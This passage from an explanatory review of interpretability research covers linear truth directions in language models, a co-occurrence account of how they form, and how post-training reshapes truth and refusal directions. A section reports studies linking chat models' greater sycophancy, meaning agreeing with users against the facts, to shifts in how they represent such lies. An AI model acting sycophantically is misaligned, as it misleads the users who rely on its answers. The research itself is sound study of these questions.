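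| Ann believes the statement and Ben doesn't. Who is right? | Ann | Ben | Ben |
| Which country does the statement mention? | Canada | Canada | Canada |

A second run would instead replace everything except the part along the truth direction. If that direction carries most of the information the model uses to judge the statement, the answers to the first two questions should hardly change. A larger change would mean that the model also uses information outside that direction.

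Researchers would also have to check the later layers, because the illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network would pass both tests. After the change, units in those layers should stay within the range they reach on ordinary true statements. Repeating the procedure with random directions and with the direction from likely text would show whether the answers depend on truth or on something that accompanies it.

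## Why training would produce a shared direction

Language models learn by predicting text without labels showing which sentences are true, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should form. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way it could happen and demonstrates it in a model small enough to analyse mathematically.

### The co-occurrence hypothesis

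One explanation starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. An encyclopedia article is usually accurate throughout, while a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that distinguishes these kinds of text can better predict the next claim. Earlier work had proposed that models use style to distinguish truthful and untruthful kinds of author, but this explanation doesn't require any difference in style.

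Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events had not happened. In 0.090% of pairs of events from the same article, neither event had happened, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support because the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article was accurate. An accurate sentence such as "The talks did not take place" would count as false.

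The researchers then built artificial data in which they controlled the co-occurrence. Each example has four tokens, a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

A model can memorise the correct attributes but can't predict random ones. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give "Rome" a probability of about ρ every time. If it checks the first pair, it can be almost certain of "Rome" after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, this check reduces the average prediction error by

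H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, because false examples are then rare.

### How a one-layer model separates true from false

The simplest model has one attention head, which averages information from the tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. Each token has one coordinate for its role as an input and another for its role as a prediction. Training changes only the matrix that transforms each token's vector before the averaging. After training, the model works roughly as follows:

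1. For "France", the matrix adds "Paris" as a prediction and subtracts "France" as an input.
2. For "Paris", it adds "France" as an input and subtracts "Paris" as a prediction.
3. Attention averages the two results. For the true pair "France, Paris", everything cancels. For "France, Tokyo", nothing does, because "Tokyo" adds "Japan" and subtracts "Tokyo". Four terms are left over.
4. The model adds this average to the current token's own vector and a marker for its position. The leftover terms make the total longer for a false pair.
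5. Normalisation divides the total by its length. Anything that was the same in both cases, such as the position marker, is now larger for the true pair.

Suppose every term has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. At the second token, the average halves each leftover term. The total has length √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 for a true pair and √(1 + 1 + 4 × ¼) ≈ 1.73 for a false one. After normalisation, the position marker has size 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/1.73 ≈ 0.58 for a false one. The marker's direction is now a truth direction, because a cut-off of 0.64 along it separates true pairs from false ones.

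No linear probe could separate true subject-attribute pairs from false ones before normalisation. At that stage, each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". A linear probe must give the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false pairs, so it can't score both true pairs higher than both false ones.

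The difference in length also controls the model's confidence. After "France, Paris, Italy", the score for "Rome" stands out. After "France, Tokyo, Italy", the leftover score for "Paris" ties with the score for "Rome", and dividing by a greater length brings all the scores closer together. The truth signal is useful in this model because it adjusts how much the model relies on what it has memorised.

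### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all of a one-layer model, including its token vectors and attention, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty whether the first pair was true or false. True and false pairs became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time.

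The separation came later when false examples were rarer. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contained no false examples. The trained model also relied on cancellation. The vectors for a subject and its correct attribute were nearly opposite along the main axis of variation, so their average was close to zero. As in the simpler model, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

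The same two phases occurred in small transformers that had feed-forward networks as well as attention, trained on English sentences from CounterFact, the collection of factual statements that Vicidomini also used. The experiments show that co-occurrence can be enough to produce a truth direction. However, the researchers paired every true sentence with another true one and every false sentence with another false one, so the results don't show that ordinary text contains enough co-occurrence to produce one.

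### Checks in pretrained models

If models track the truthfulness of a text, false sentences should make them less likely to continue with a correct fact. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. This fits the hypothesis, though comparison with random vectors of the same length would strengthen the evidence.

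They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developer, EleutherAI, published copies of the model saved throughout training. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and the ones before the last were either all true or all false. The task for a linear probe was to distinguish these two kinds of prompt.

| Training step | Final facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
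|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The researchers see some resemblance to the two phases here, because the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. But the probe already performed better than chance when the model had learned only a quarter of the facts, so memorisation and separation developed largely together. They suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training.

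In Pythia, the separation emerged gradually over many layers, and normalisation did not seem to create it. Large models therefore probably do not compute a truth signal through the one-layer mechanism, but training may still favour such a signal for the same reason.

### Sharing across relations and tasks

The theory's largest gap is that it does not settle the main question about truth directions, whether different kinds of truth share one. The artificial data contain a single relation between subjects and attributes. In the experiments with English sentences, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained each model on only one relation, such as where people work, and they leave generalisation between relations to future work.

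The hypothesis could be extended to explain why different relations share a direction. If pages that get capitals wrong also tend to get birthplaces wrong, a model would benefit from a signal that combines evidence from both. This wouldn't require a shared direction, however, because later layers could learn to respond to two separate ones. Researchers could test the explanation by training some small models on documents where two relations tend to be right or wrong together, and others on documents where the errors are independent. If co-occurrence causes sharing, a probe trained on one relation should transfer to the other much better in the first group of models.

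The one-layer mechanism also works only for facts that a model has memorised, because it compares a memorised attribute with the one in the text. A model has no memorised attribute for "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", so it would have to compute the answer first, possibly in later layers. This would fit Poulis and colleagues' finding that probes transfer well among simple facts but poorly to counting and multi-step arithmetic.

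Negation causes a different problem. A signal that detects only a mismatch between "Paris" and "Egypt" would mark "The city of Paris is not in Egypt" as false, the same trouble that a probe trained only on affirmative statements has. The model would need another step to handle "not", and the theory doesn't include one.

In the artificial data, the attribute that most often follows a subject counts as "true". If a misconception were more common in a model's training text than the correct fact, this mechanism would lead the model to represent the misconception as true. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect a direction that separates truth from common belief.

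### How later training affects truth directions

If the truth direction comes from predicting text, it should exist before a model learns to follow instructions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained difference-in-means probes on five sets of simple statements and tested them on a sixth. On statements about cities, a probe trained on base Llama classified the chat model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. Across all six sets, the two probes' accuracies differed by at most four percentage points in Llama and five in Mistral.

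The base model's truth direction also changed the chat model's answers about as well as the chat model's own direction. When the researchers shifted activations along each direction to switch answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", the effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. For simple facts, later training seems to leave the truth direction largely intact.

Ying and colleagues got a different result for sycophantic lies when they compared how well probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detect these lies in base and chat models.

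| Llama model | AUROC in base version | AUROC in chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The directions were also more alike in the base models. These findings are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because the direction for simple facts could have stayed the same while the representation of sycophantic lies moved away from it.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. One possible mechanism is that a model is less likely to say things it represents as false, and that this effect weakens once it no longer represents sycophantic answers as it does other falsehoods. But the evidence is only a correlation between two things that change during the same training. Training that rewards agreement could make a model more sycophantic and separately alter how it represents a conversation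 with a user. Giving sycophantic answers more often could also have caused the change in representation.

The size of the change also depends on the method. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, it appeared only when the researchers applied a stronger penalty to large probe weights. A base model and its chat version may also answer the original question differently, so a reply that contradicts one model's earlier answer may not contradict the other's. To test the suggestion, researchers could train copies of one base model with different amounts of reward for agreeing with users, then check whether the representation shifts before the behaviour does. They could also try to reverse the shift in a chat model and see whether the model becomes less sycophantic.

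### What safety training adds to refusal

Arditi and colleagues' results from base models, described earlier, suggest that safety training uses an existing representation of harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports supporting evidence from Gemma.

In this 2025 study, an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98. Most of the refusal direction can therefore be built from features found in the base model, although a large dictionary of features might also reconstruct many unrelated directions fairly well.

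Neither result shows that a base model's own direction controls refusal. Du and colleagues tested this by computing a refusal direction in each version of Llama 3.1 8B and adding it while the models processed harmless requests. They included a third version, fine-tuned on a public set of example instructions and replies. Without an added direction, all three versions refused at most 1% of these requests.

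| Source of the direction | Model it was added to | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 59% |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 85% |
| Base | Chat | 8% |
| Fine-tuned | Chat | 98% |
| Chat | Chat | 100% |

The base direction had a strong effect in the fine-tuned model but hardly any in the chat model. Its cosine similarity with the directions from both other versions was very low. Du and colleagues conclude that later training changes the refusal direction, but the 85% in the fine-tuned model shows that the old direction can still work after the change. The fine-tuned and chat models were trained separately from the same base model, so the fine-tuned model isn't a halfway stage between the other two, and the table can't show at which stage of the chat model's training the base direction lost its effect.

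An invented example shows how this can fit with the findings of Arditi and colleagues. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by (10, 1) in a base model, and safety training makes refusal depend on the second entry reaching 5. The chat model's refusal direction is then (0, 1). Harmful requests already score higher along this direction in the base model, as Arditi and colleagues found. But the cosine between (10, 1) and (0, 1) is only about 0.1, and adding (10, 1) to the chat model's activations raises the second entry by 1, too little to cause a refusal. In this example, safety training enlarges a small existing difference and connects it to refusal.

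The effect of refusal training can also depend on what the model learned just before it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they can't answer. Training on unanswerable questions first preserved the models' general abilities and factual accuracy, but training on harmful requests first substantially reduced them.

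### Whether one explanation covers both concepts

Part of the explanation for truth could also apply to harmfulness. A request for help with a crime changes what text is likely to follow, so representing harm should help a model predict text even before any safety training. This would explain why the base models that Arditi and colleagues studied already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

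Refusal itself probably needs a different explanation. Safety training gives a model many different harmful requests and rewards much the same kind of reply to all of them. A single shared signal is an efficient way to produce that reply, because later layers then need to respond only to that signal. In Zhao and colleagues' retraining experiment, models trained to accept harmful requests still represented them as harmful, which suggests that the representations of harm and refusal have separate origins.

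However, what a model learns from text overlaps with what safety training adds. Base Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of the harmful requests in Du and colleagues' test. People decline requests in ordinary writing, and web pages collected since 2022 may also contain refusals copied from chatbots. Some of what looks like a natural precursor of refusal in a recent base model may therefore come from the safety training of earlier models.
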